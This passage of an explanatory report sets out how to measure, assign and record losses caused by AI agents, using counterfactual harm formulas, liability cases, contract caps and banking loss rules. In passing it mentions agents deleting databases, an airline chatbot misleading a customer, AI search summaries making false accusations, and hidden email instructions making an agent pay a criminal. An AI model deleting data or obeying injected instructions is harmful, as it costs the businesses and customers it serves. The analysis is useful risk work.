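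The employee baseline suits a manager who wants to know how much the agent's bad judgement cost. If the manager is deciding whether to keep the agent at all, the comparison should also include the employee's wages. The previous version is a better baseline for a claim against the vendor, since it isolates the effect of the update. In the example, it makes the loss $8,400 lower, because the old version was already slightly more generous than staff and the retailer had tolerated that. The result of using an agent that follows the rule exactly as the baseline depends on how somebody interprets the rule, even though this sounds like the fairest comparison.

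### Harm compared with a default action

Philosophers have argued about baselines for a long time, and two groups of researchers have turned their arguments into formulas. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action, which the analyst has to name. Let y be the actual outcome, y* an outcome that the default action might have produced, and U the value of an outcome to the person concerned. Then

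harm = Σ P(y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where P(y*) is the probability of each alternative outcome, given what actually happened, and the sum covers all of them. Alternatives that would have been worse add nothing to the harm. They go into a matching sum for benefit.

Suppose an AI agent grants a late refund of $140, and harm is measured as the money the retailer loses compared with leaving the decision to staff. If the retailer knows only that staff would have refused 65% of such requests, the harm is 0.65 × $140, or $91. Over 1,200 such refunds, that comes to $109,200.

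Richens and colleagues also prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its average value minus the default's. Two actions can therefore have the same average result and very different harms. For example, suppose half of the patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, but Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated. Someone who cares more about causing harm than about missing a benefit can subtract an extra multiple of the expected harm from each action's average value before choosing.

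### Harm compared with a default outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being, or utility, where Richens and colleagues use a default action. An action harms a person if it leaves that person below the default level and if it, rather than some alternative, caused the worse outcome. The same three researchers give an amount in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). If d is the default utility, u(o) the utility of the actual outcome and u(o′) the utility of the alternative outcome, then

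harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)).

When there are several alternatives, they take the one that gives the largest harm.

Their example is a restaurant tip. Alice's bill is $100, the customary tip is 20%, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so the default utility is 0.2. Alice has only $5 in cash and no other way to tip. If she leaves all $5, the harm is zero, because no available alternative was better for the waiter. If she leaves $1, the harm is min(0.2, 0.05) − 0.01, or 0.04. If she has $30, she harms the waiter only by leaving less than $20, because the waiter would prefer $30 but has no reason to expect it.

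The default varies with custom. As Beckers and colleagues point out, an American waiter who gets no tip has a much stronger claim to have been harmed than a waiter in a European country where nobody expects one. They see this flexibility as an advantage because disagreements about harm are often about the default.

People can also disagree about which alternatives existed. In another example from the same paper, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, and the passenger, Bob, suffers a minor injury. The manufacturer considers only two options, the fence and the crash. Bob argues that the car should have alerted him so that he could steer around the obstacle. People could similarly disagree about whether the refund agent could have passed doubtful requests to a person.

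Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never be harmful under Richens and colleagues' formula, because the formula would compare the action with itself. They argue that a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a drug that triggers a rare allergic reaction has harmed the patient, even though following the guidelines was the default. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that using it doesn't imply moral approval. To find out whether the drug was harmful, they say, one should compare giving it with giving no drug.

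The default action is more practical for pricing a firm's loss, because the analyst has to name one alternative and can handle uncertainty about it with ordinary probabilities. The default outcome works better for a customer's complaint, where the important question is what the customer was entitled to expect.

### Refusals and other omissions

The philosopher Ben Bradley objected to the counterfactual account with a story that Hanna retells in *Harm*. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, then decides to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him. That seems wrong, because Batman has only failed to benefit him.

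Both formulas avoid this result if the analyst chooses a suitable default. Richens and colleagues make "no gift" the default action, and Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at the level Robin has without the clubs. Under both formulas, a shop assistant who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for does harm the customer. Similarly, the refund agent does not harm someone by refusing them $140 they have no claim to, but refusing it to someone who was in hospital may well harm them.

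The result now depends mostly on the default, but neither formula specifies it. Purves, in *Harming as making worse off*, tries to avoid needing a default by counting only events that *make* a person as badly off as they are, leaving out events that merely *allow* it. Critics reply that this fails when an action leaves someone well off but an alternative would have left them even better off.

Alastair Norcross goes further, arguing that we can sensibly call an act worse for someone than one alternative and better than another, but not harmful without qualification. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the ordinary practice of simply calling some acts harmful. Whichever view is right, a loss report should follow Norcross and print the baseline next to the figure, because the loss for the same nine days can correctly be given as $168,000 against one baseline and $100,800 against another.

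### Losses that would have happened anyway

Suppose the agent wrongly pays a late $140 refund to a customer who would otherwise have disputed the original card payment the next day and won. The retailer would have lost the $140 either way, so a simple comparison with what would have happened without the error shows no loss.

Richens and colleagues discuss a version of what philosophers call the preemption problem, in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, yet Alice has clearly harmed him. They solve this by measuring only the direct effect of Alice's act. They keep fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing and remove Alice's theft, which leaves Bob with his clubs. Beckers and colleagues get the same answer from their definition of causation, which lets an analyst hold some facts as they were while changing the action.

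Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets an analyst tailor the result, because their rivals give no principle for choosing which effects to keep fixed. Richens and colleagues reply with a counterexample in which an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier during a rescue, and a second shoots him because no rescue takes place. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But if the analyst holds fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition of Beckers and colleagues classifies the officer's decision as harmful.

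Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* defends a revised counterfactual account meant to solve that problem, but other philosophers argue that every attempt so far to fix the counterfactual account fails. Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* attributes the difficulty to judging all acts by one criterion, and proposes comparing an act only with the alternatives relevant to the question being asked.

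That suggestion fits the disputed card payment well. An insurer that aims to restore the retailer's finances should pay nothing for this refund, since a $140 payout would leave the retailer richer than if the agent had acted correctly. But a manager checking the agent's judgement should still record a mistake.

### An agent that helps some customers and hurts others

An update can improve the average result and still leave many people worse off. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines two measures of this harm. The harm rate is the share of people who do worse under the action that is better on average, and the harm value is their total loss divided by the number of people, including those who weren't harmed.

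In a hypothetical example, 1,000 customers each ask for $140 and have a good reason. The old agent pays 300 of them. The new one pays 500 but refuses 100 whom the old one would have paid, so the harm rate is 10%. Averaged over all 1,000 customers, the harm value is $14 and the benefit from the 300 newly paid customers is $42, for a net gain of $28 per customer. A customer service director might be pleased with that result, but 100 customers still lost $140 each, and other customers' gains don't resolve their complaints.

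If the retailer knew only that the old agent paid 300 requests and the new one 500, it could not tell that 100 people were harmed. The number could be anything from 0 to 300. The retailer can narrow this range by replaying the same requests through both versions, whereas medical researchers usually need further assumptions to do so, because they cannot give the same patient two treatments and compare the outcomes.

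Ranking options by the number of people harmed can also produce a circular ranking. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with tuberculosis patients. At least half of the patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utility, which cannot produce a circular ranking. A retailer choosing among three versions of an agent could also avoid the problem by measuring every version against the same baseline, which would preserve the information about who loses.

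Adding up the harm also ignores how it is distributed. People object more strongly to a policy if the same total harm falls on one identifiable group, so Beckers and colleagues propose adding a penalty when a group's average harm exceeds the overall average by a set amount. This could apply if, for example, the 100 refused customers had all written in poor English. In the simulated returns of Borkakoty and colleagues, customers with extraverted or neurotic personalities got slightly better results relative to the company's interests than others did, a difference nobody would have written into a refund policy.

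### Estimating the refund loss

Staff at the invented retailer would have refused 65% of the 200 sampled refunds. With staff practice as the baseline, the estimated gross loss is therefore 65% of $168,000, or $109,200.

A different random sample would have given a slightly different percentage. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.65 ± 0.066,

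or about $98,000 to $120,000. Because the sample covers a sixth of all the refunds, a correction for the small population would narrow this slightly, to between $99,000 and $119,000.

The calculation assumes that wrong refunds were about the same size as proper ones. If the wrong ones averaged $150, the loss would be 780 × $150, or $117,000. The retailer can remove this assumption by adding up the dollars wrongly refunded in the sampled files instead of counting the wrong refunds. The retailer also needs a separate sample of refused requests, because it cannot find customers the agent wrongly refused by reviewing payments.

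The larger uncertainty is about what the rule means. Suppose the reviewers judge the same 200 files again under two written definitions of "exceptional circumstances". The strict definition requires that the customer was physically unable to return the goods. The loose one accepts any cause outside the customer's control.

| Reading of "exceptional circumstances" | Share staff should have paid | Loss | Range from sampling error alone |
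|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | $134,400 | $125,000 to $144,000 |
| Current staff practice | 35% | $109,200 | $98,000 to $120,000 |
| Loose | 50% | $84,000 | $72,000 to $96,000 |

The strict and loose estimates differ by $50,400, more than twice the width of the sampling range for staff practice. Reviewing all 1,200 refunds would eliminate the sampling error but would not change that difference. After the first 200 files, the retailer would therefore learn more by using training material, old decisions and emails to staff to establish what its rule meant before the incident than by paying people to read more requests.

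The retailer should report $109,200 as its estimate under staff practice and show the other two rows beside it. An average of the three would not correspond to any reading of the rule.

### Lost sales, data, staff time and reputation

Refunds are easy to value because each one is a known amount. For less direct losses, insurers and courts rely on specialists who estimate what a business would have earned "but for" the event. Insurers apply the same reasoning to business interruption insurance, which covers profit lost while damage or a breakdown disrupts trading.

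Imagine a different incident at the invented retailer, in which an agent deletes the order database and the online shop closes for a day. A damages expert might proceed as follows:

1. Forecast the day's sales from the same weekday in earlier weeks and years, adjusted for growth and season: $180,000.
2. Subtract actual sales, from the retailer's physical shops: $50,000. The shortfall is $130,000.
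3. Subtract purchases that customers merely postponed. Sales over the next week are $40,000 above forecast, which leaves $90,000.
4. Subtract costs that the retailer avoided. If goods, delivery and card fees take 70% of each sale, the lost profit is $27,000.
5. Add reasonable extra spending to limit the damage, such as $6,000 for temporary staff to take orders by phone.

The loss is $33,000, about a quarter of the $130,000 that a manager might have quoted on the day. The forecast is the weakest step. An expert can test it on ordinary days, when the actual result is known. If the forecast usually misses by 10%, the lost profit could easily be $5,400 higher or lower.

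Lost data is worth what it costs to restore or recreate, plus the business lost in the meantime, regardless of what the firm originally spent collecting it. A sensible firm would not recreate data if doing so cost more than the profit the data would bring, so that lost profit is the most the data can be worth. For PocketOS's customers, the hours spent rebuilding bookings would be a large part of the claim. An estimate should also be dated, because recovering data can reduce the loss within days, as it did in the PocketOS case.

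The cost of staff time is easy to overstate. If three reviewers each spend six minutes on every one of 200 refunds, they use 60 hours, or $2,400 at $40 an hour. But if they are salaried and do it in normal hours, the retailer would have paid them anyway, and its loss is the value of whatever work they put off. Overtime pay and outside contractors' fees are much easier to defend in a claim.

Damage to reputation matters financially when customers leave or buy less, so the best evidence is their later behaviour. In the reversed version of the refund example, the agent wrongly refuses 1,200 customers. Suppose 30% of them stop shopping with the retailer within a year, compared with 20% of 1,200 similar customers who had no dispute. The retailer has then lost about 120 customers because of the refusals. If each would have brought in $50 of profit a year, the loss is $6,000 a year, with a 95% range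 of roughly $3,900 to $8,100. This estimate depends on how well the two groups match, and people who return goods late may be less loyal to begin with. A retailer that also claims lost sales to the same customers would count the same money twice.

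## Dividing the loss among the firm, its suppliers and the model provider

At the invented retailer, the vendor's update, the vague refund rule and nine days of unchecked totals all contributed to the loss. If the update brought in a new version of the underlying model, the model provider contributed too. Replaying the requests can show how much difference each of these made, but not who owes money for it. A model provider whose product worked as described may have contributed to the loss and still owe nothing. A vendor that owes something may pay only part of it, because its contract limits the amount or it has gone bankrupt.

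### What a firm owes customers its AI misleads

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay.

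In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The claimant has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another.

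Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$10 more than the sum Rivers used, so the award looks C$10 too small. His baseline is also debatable, because he accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the full fare. Without the chatbot's mistake, Moffatt would have bought no tickets. Rivers instead based the damages on the price the chatbot had led Moffatt to expect.

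A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and this one concerned a chatbot that only gave information. Air Canada relied on contract terms without filing a copy of them, so the case doesn't show whether such terms could have protected it. But the decision's reasoning easily extends to an agent that acts, because the law attributes an agent's actions to the people or companies behind it. If the refund agent wrongly refused 1,200 customers, the retailer could not answer their claims by referring the customers to its vendor.

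### Claims against the company that built the system

Outsiders sometimes sue the supplier as well. In July 2024, a California court allowed a discrimination case to go ahead against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. According to Li, the court held that both Workday and the employers using its software could be directly liable for discriminatory hiring decisions. In May 2025, the court let the case proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

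The hypothetical retailer could sue its vendor for negligence if, for example, the vendor had released the update without testing it on past refund requests. A harder problem is that the retailer's loss is purely financial, with no injury or damaged property. Courts in the US, Britain and other common-law countries are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for such losses, especially between businesses that could have dealt with the risk in a contract. Negligent misrepresentation, the basis of Moffatt's claim, is one of the recognised exceptions.

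Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers explained that they had read in Google search results that the company had settled with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued the company. Wolf River blamed AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above search results, and sued Google for defamation in March 2025.

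One customer had ended a contract worth $150,000. Wolf River put its 2024 damages at $24.7 million, and three months later estimated its damages in the case at $110 million to $210 million. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the suit as considerably stronger than some earlier ones over AI output, because Wolf River appears to have evidence of lost business and not to be a public figure. In the US, public figures must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, which is difficult when software wrote it.

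In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. The ruling did not address Google's liability, and no decision on that seems to have followed. In July, Google failed to end another suit, by the activist Robby Starbuck (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). A German court held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, and Google said it would appeal (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Reuters, 2026). An agent that emailed a supplier's customers to say the supplier was bankrupt could expose its deployer to the same kind of claim.

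### Europe's new product liability rules

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The EU's revised directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), settles a long argument by classing software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, and so does a company that puts its own name on somebody else's product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a firm selling an agent under its own brand is therefore liable for harm from the agent's defects even if the firm was careful.

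The invented retailer gains almost nothing from this because only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Financial loss alone doesn't qualify. The table applies these limits to some hypothetical losses from a defective agent.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A home-automation agent switches off the heating and a burst pipe ruins a family's furniture | Yes, as property damage |
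| A personal assistant deletes the only copies of a family's photos | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| The assistant deletes photos that the family can restore from a free backup | Usually nothing to compensate |
| The assistant deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the freelancer uses the data for work |
| A refund agent wrongly refuses a customer $140 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
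| A refund agent overpays $168,000 of a retailer's money | No, because the loss is purely financial and the retailer is a company |

The limits on cover for professional use are stricter for data than for objects. If an agent wrecks a laptop that its owner uses both at home and for work, the laptop is covered, but any files on it that the owner uses even partly for work are not. This rule would also have excluded the PocketOS database.

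For people who can claim, the directive makes proof easier. They still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. But once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the law requires a product to keep logs, missing logs can count as a breach of safety rules. If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes the causal link.

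Claims about AI will often depend on a further presumption. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the technology is too complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof hard. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. It can still argue that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless national law removes that defence.

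When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover all of it from any one of them. If a defective model made an agent cause the damage, the victim could pursue either the vendor or the model provider, which would probably count as a component manufacturer. Whoever paid could then seek a contribution from the other. The model provider would have a defence if the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions. No contract between the companies can reduce what they owe the victim, and national law cannot cap it. An insurer that has compensated the victim can take over the claim.

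The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though an update that substantially modifies an agent may bring it under the new rules. Germany's parliament passed its law implementing the new directive on 8 October, but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Januschewsky advises Austrian software makers to prepare as if the law were already in force, because the directive leaves the country little discretion. Until Austria acts, victims there may have difficulty using the new rules, because an EU directive generally doesn't create obligations for private companies until national law adopts it.

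In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output, but the Commission later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split in October 2026 over bringing such rules back. For now, anyone in the EU with a purely financial loss from an agent depends mainly on national contract and negligence law.

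### What the supplier's contract allows

For the retailer's own loss, the contract with the vendor matters more than any of these laws. The retailer has to find a promise that the vendor broke. Business software suppliers typically promise that a service will match its documentation, and AI suppliers usually warn that outputs may be wrong and that the customer should check them. An update could make an agent more generous without breaking such a promise. The retailer would be in a much stronger position if the vendor had promised in the contract, for example, that no update would change more than 2% of decisions on an agreed set of past requests.

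Most contracts include a liability cap, which limits what the supplier pays even after a clear breach. The cap is often equal to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the invented retailer pays $60,000 a year for its agent, such a cap would be $60,000, however large the loss. Courts usually enforce a cap that two businesses have agreed to, but they may refuse to in cases of fraud and, in some countries, gross negligence.

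Contracts also commonly exclude consequential loss, which depends on the customer's particular circumstances, but not direct loss, which follows naturally from the breach. Money that a refund agent wrongly pays out looks like a direct loss. Profit lost while an online shop is closed is harder to classify, so many contracts exclude lost profits and lost data by name. In the hypothetical one-day closure that cost the retailer $33,000, such a clause could remove $27,000 from the claim, leaving only the $6,000 for temporary staff.

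An indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses, usually from claims by outsiders. AI suppliers most often offer one for copyright claims over their systems' output, which would not cover a retailer's losses from overpaying its customers. Many contracts also require the business buying the service to indemnify the supplier against claims arising from that business's use of it, so a retailer could have to pay its supplier's legal costs.

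ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from AI agents with the client. A large client may be able to negotiate different terms, but a small retailer will probably have to accept the standard ones or find another supplier.

The vendor faces a similar problem with its model provider, and having many customers makes it worse. Suppose one faulty model update costs 50 customers at least $60,000 each, and each customer's contract caps the vendor's liability at $60,000. The vendor could owe $3 million. If its contract with the model provider caps liability at a year's fees of $400,000, the vendor can recover no more than that under the contract. Insurance may not cover the difference, since Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers.

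### Dividing a loss by fault

When a court divides a loss by comparative fault, it considers how far each party fell short of reasonable care and how much that contributed to the damage. There is no formula for the percentages. In the invented example, a judge might assign 70% to the vendor for releasing an untested update and 30% to the retailer for its vague rule and its failure to check the totals. If the retailer's loss is $105,000 after adjusting for recoveries and extra costs, the vendor would bear $73,500 and the retailer $31,500.

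Legal systems differ in how they treat a claimant who was mostly at fault. If the retailer were 55% responsible, pure comparative fault would let it recover 45% of the loss, or $47,250. Many US states would give it nothing, because they bar claims once the claimant's share of fault reaches 50% or, in some states, exceeds it.

Comparative fault also applies mainly to negligence claims. Many courts don't reduce damages for breach of contract because the claimant was partly at fault, though they can refuse to compensate losses that the claimant could reasonably have avoided after learning of the problem. The retailer could therefore recover more through a contract claim if it can identify a broken promise. Two companies negotiating a settlement can divide the loss by percentage whatever the legal basis of the claim.

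### Dividing a loss by causal contribution

The Shapley value, which Shah uses to divide a failure among the steps of an agent's run, can also divide a loss among companies, by averaging what each party's fault adds over every order of introducing the faults. The calculation needs an estimate of the loss for each combination of faults. Suppose the retailer replays its requests with the old and new versions of the agent, under both the vague rule and a clear one, and gets these invented figures:

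| Faults present | Loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | $0 |
| Retailer's vague rule only | $8,400 |
| Vendor's faulty update only | $50,400 |
| Both | $105,000 |

If the update comes first, it adds $50,400. If it comes after the vague rule, it raises the loss from $8,400 to $105,000 and so adds $96,600. The vendor's share is the average:

($50,400 + $96,600) / 2 = $73,500.

The vague rule adds $8,400 to the loss if it is counted first and $54,600 if it is counted second, so its share is the average, $31,500. The two shares add up to the whole $105,000, whereas the charges would total $151,200 if each party paid what its removal would have saved.

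These figures produce the same 70% as the hypothetical judge, but real figures might not, because a party can help cause a loss without being to blame for it. In the Air Canada case, Moffatt could have avoided the loss by following the link to the correct policy, so a causal analysis could assign him part of the loss. Rivers assigned him none, because a customer had no reason to distrust the chatbot. The refund agent's customers also helped cause its losses by asking for refunds, but those who gave honest reasons did nothing wrong.

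Shapley shares also depend on whether the calculation counts faults or companies. Suppose the $105,000 loss occurs only if the update, the vague rule and the missing daily checks are all present. If each fault counts separately, each gets a third, so the vendor bears $35,000 and the retailer bears $70,000 for its two faults. If the retailer's faults count as one because the same company committed both, the vendor and the retailer bear $52,500 each. Deciding which grouping is fair requires a reason from outside the mathematics.

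The method is still useful in a negotiation, because both sides have to state what they think would have happened without each fault. If the vendor believes that a clear rule would have prevented nearly all the loss, it can test this by running the updated agent with a clear rule.

### From a share of the loss to a payment

Suppose the vendor and the retailer agree that the vendor bears 70% of the $105,000. Their contract caps the vendor's liability at $60,000, so the retailer recovers

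min(0.70 × $105,000, $60,000) = $60,000,

not $73,500. The retailer is left with $45,000, or about 43% of the loss, although its agreed share was 30%. The order of the calculation matters. A vendor might propose paying 70% of the cap, or $42,000, but an ordinary cap limits the final amount owed and doesn't replace the loss in the calculation.

The vendor reaches the $60,000 cap once its share of the $105,000 loss is about 57%. Raising that share from 60% to 80% would therefore gain the retailer nothing, and the retailer should not pay an expert to argue for it. It would do better to spend the money on showing that the vendor broke a promise, or that the loss falls under an exception to the cap.

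The retailer also has to consider the cost and risk of a lawsuit. If it has a 60% chance of winning the full $60,000 and would spend an unrecoverable $15,000 on lawyers and experts, the claim is worth about $21,000 on average. An early settlement offer of $30,000 would then be attractive, even though it is less than a third of the loss.

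## Recording the loss under rules borrowed from banks

Whatever settlement the invented retailer and its vendor reach, the retailer also has to record the incident in a form it can compare with the next one. Retailers have no common rules for this, but banks have had them for about two decades. Those rules deal with several problems that agents create, such as whether to count 1,200 small mistakes as one loss or many.

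### Why banks keep these records

A bank can fail for reasons other than bad loans. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after one trader in Singapore hid losses of more than £800 million. Supervisors later made banks hold capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, against events of this kind. To decide how much capital to require, supervisors needed records of what such events had cost.

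The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems" or from external events. The definition includes legal costs such as fines and settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. It covers an agent's mistake but not all of the consequences. If customers stop shopping with the retailer after a wrongful refusal, a loss database that followed the bank rules would leave out the lost profit.

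The detailed rules are in OPE25, the *Standardised approach* chapter of the Basel Committee's rulebook. The chapter does not mention AI agents, and a retailer does not have to follow it, so the retailer can copy what is useful and change the rest.

### Which costs and recoveries count

Under the Basel rules, the gross loss includes the direct charge to the firm's profits, outside expenses directly linked to the event (such as lawyers' and advisers' fees), and the cost of restoring whatever the event damaged. It excludes routine maintenance, insurance premiums and later improvements.

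In the invented example, the retailer paid out $109,200 more than its staff would have. It also paid an outside forensic firm $15,000 to investigate, so the gross loss is $124,200. If the firm had also built a system to monitor daily refund totals, the retailer would exclude the cost of that system from the loss, because it would own something it did not have before the incident.

A recovery is money or another economic benefit that arrives later from a third party, such as an insurance payment or the return of a misdirected transfer. Some customers sent back goods, which the retailer resold for $19,200:

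$109,200 + $15,000 − $19,200 = $105,000 net loss.

The $19,200 covers only goods from customers whom staff would have refused. The other customers would have returned their goods anyway, so counting those goods would understate the loss.

Banks can subtract a recovery from a loss only after receiving the payment. If the vendor agrees to pay the $60,000 allowed by its liability cap, the retailer's net loss stays at $105,000 until the money arrives and then falls to $45,000. The vendor could dispute the debt or go bankrupt before paying. Banks must also be able to separate insurance payments from other recoveries, which helps an insurer see what the firm's losses would have been without a policy.

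A provision is an amount a firm sets aside in its accounts for a probable future cost. It counts as a loss immediately, and the final payment adds only the difference. In the Committee's example, a bank sets aside €1 million for a legal claim in 2018 and settles for €1.2 million in 2019. It records a loss of €1 million in 2018 and another €200,000 in 2019.

The rules are less useful for recording harm to customers. Under them, a bank that overbills a client by mistake and refunds the money within the same accounting period has no operational loss. In the reversed version of the refund example, the agent wrongly refuses refunds to 1,200 customers. If the retailer discovered this and paid them before the end of its financial year, the same reasoning would give a loss of zero, apart from any extra costs, even though the customers might have waited months for $168,000. A firm that wants its records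 to show this needs a separate entry for harm to others.

### When the loss happened

Banks record the date an event began, the date they discovered it, and the date or dates it reached their accounts. Suppose the retailer's vendor installed the update on 2 March 2026 and the retailer noticed the problem on 11 March. The refunds reached the accounts daily between those dates, the forensic firm's bill came in April, and the retailer resold the goods in May.

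The same losses can look very different depending on which of these dates is used. In a letter to US regulators, the Bank Policy Institute (2026) and four other business groups put the operational losses of eight large US banks in 2008, their worst year, at 15.5% of revenue. The figure assigns each loss to the year of the event that caused it. Many of the losses were legal settlements over the financial crisis that the banks paid over several later years, so no single year's accounts showed the full amount. The groups had a reason to point this out because they were arguing for lower capital requirements, but they are right about the effect.

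The Basel rules use the accounting date to build the data set, which suits a supervisor who wants to know how much a bank lost each year. But the retailer needs the date of each action to find out whether an update made an agent worse, so it should keep all three dates. The gap between occurrence and discovery is also worth tracking, because an agent keeps making the same mistake until somebody notices.

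### One loss event or 1,200

Banks may leave out any loss event below €20,000, and national supervisors can let larger banks use a €100,000 threshold when calculating average losses. A threshold saves much clerical work on losses too small to threaten a bank, but it can exclude nearly all the losses from agent errors. The retailer's refunds averaged $140, so if it treated them as 1,200 separate losses, every one would fall far below the threshold. The $15,000 forensic bill would also be too small by itself, so the entire $105,000 loss would go unrecorded.

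The Basel rules avoid this by requiring banks to group all losses with a common trigger or root cause into one event. In the Committee's example, criminals defraud many customers after a data breach. The bank combines all the reimbursements, and sometimes the cost of replacing cards, into a single loss. The threshold applies to the event's total after recoveries, even if the bank records the costs in different years. An event that costs €16,000 in one year and €7,000 in the next is included.

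To group losses, somebody has to know their cause, and a single refund does not show it. Software can help by grouping all disputed decisions of the same kind made by the same version of the agent.

The choice of root cause also changes the size of the event. If the retailer blames the update, the event lasts nine days. If it blames the vague refund rule, the event should also include excess refunds from before the update, because the old version already paid 40% of these requests, while staff would have paid 35%. The Committee expects banks to have a written grouping policy. The retailer should write one before an incident, since afterwards it could merge or split losses to suit itself. Its insurance policy may have a different rule for combining losses, so the retailer should record each refund as well as the total.

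Quick detection can also keep an event out of the data. The retailer overpaid about $12,100 a day. If it had noticed the same fault after one day and needed no outside investigators, the loss would have been below the bank threshold. Under that threshold, a firm with good monitoring would have almost no record of its agents' errors. A threshold made sense when people filled in forms, but a retailer can log every disputed refund automatically, so it should set its threshold near zero.

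### Where an agent's error fits

The Basel rules sort losses into seven event types. An agent could cause a loss in any of them.

| Event type | What it covers | Hypothetical loss involving an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Deliberate theft, fraud or rule-breaking that involves somebody inside the firm | An employee tells the agent to pay refunds to a friend |
| External fraud | Theft, fraud or hacking by outsiders | Hidden instructions in an email make the agent send money to a criminal |
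| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment or safety law, and discrimination | A hiring agent rejects applicants because of their age |
| Clients, products and business practices | Failure to meet an obligation to clients, or a flawed product | A bank's advice agent recommends an unsuitable investment |
| Damage to physical assets | Damage from natural disasters or other events | An agent turns off an office's heating and a pipe bursts |
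| Business disruption and system failures | Interrupted business and failed hardware or software | An agent deletes the order database and the online shop closes |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed transactions and processes, and disputes with suppliers | The refund agent overpays customers |

The overpaid refunds are best treated as a process failure. The Committee's examples of this type include "model / system misoperation" and badly performed tasks. System failure fits less well because the examples for that type include power cuts and telecommunications faults, and here the system never stopped working. A manager could still argue for it because a software update caused the problem.

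If the same update had made the agent refuse valid requests, the loss would fit better under conduct towards clients, because the retailer would have failed to give customers what it owed them. The software fault and the repair could be the same in both cases. The Committee also lists "model errors" among product flaws, which belong to the client category, so two careful employees could classify the same incident differently.

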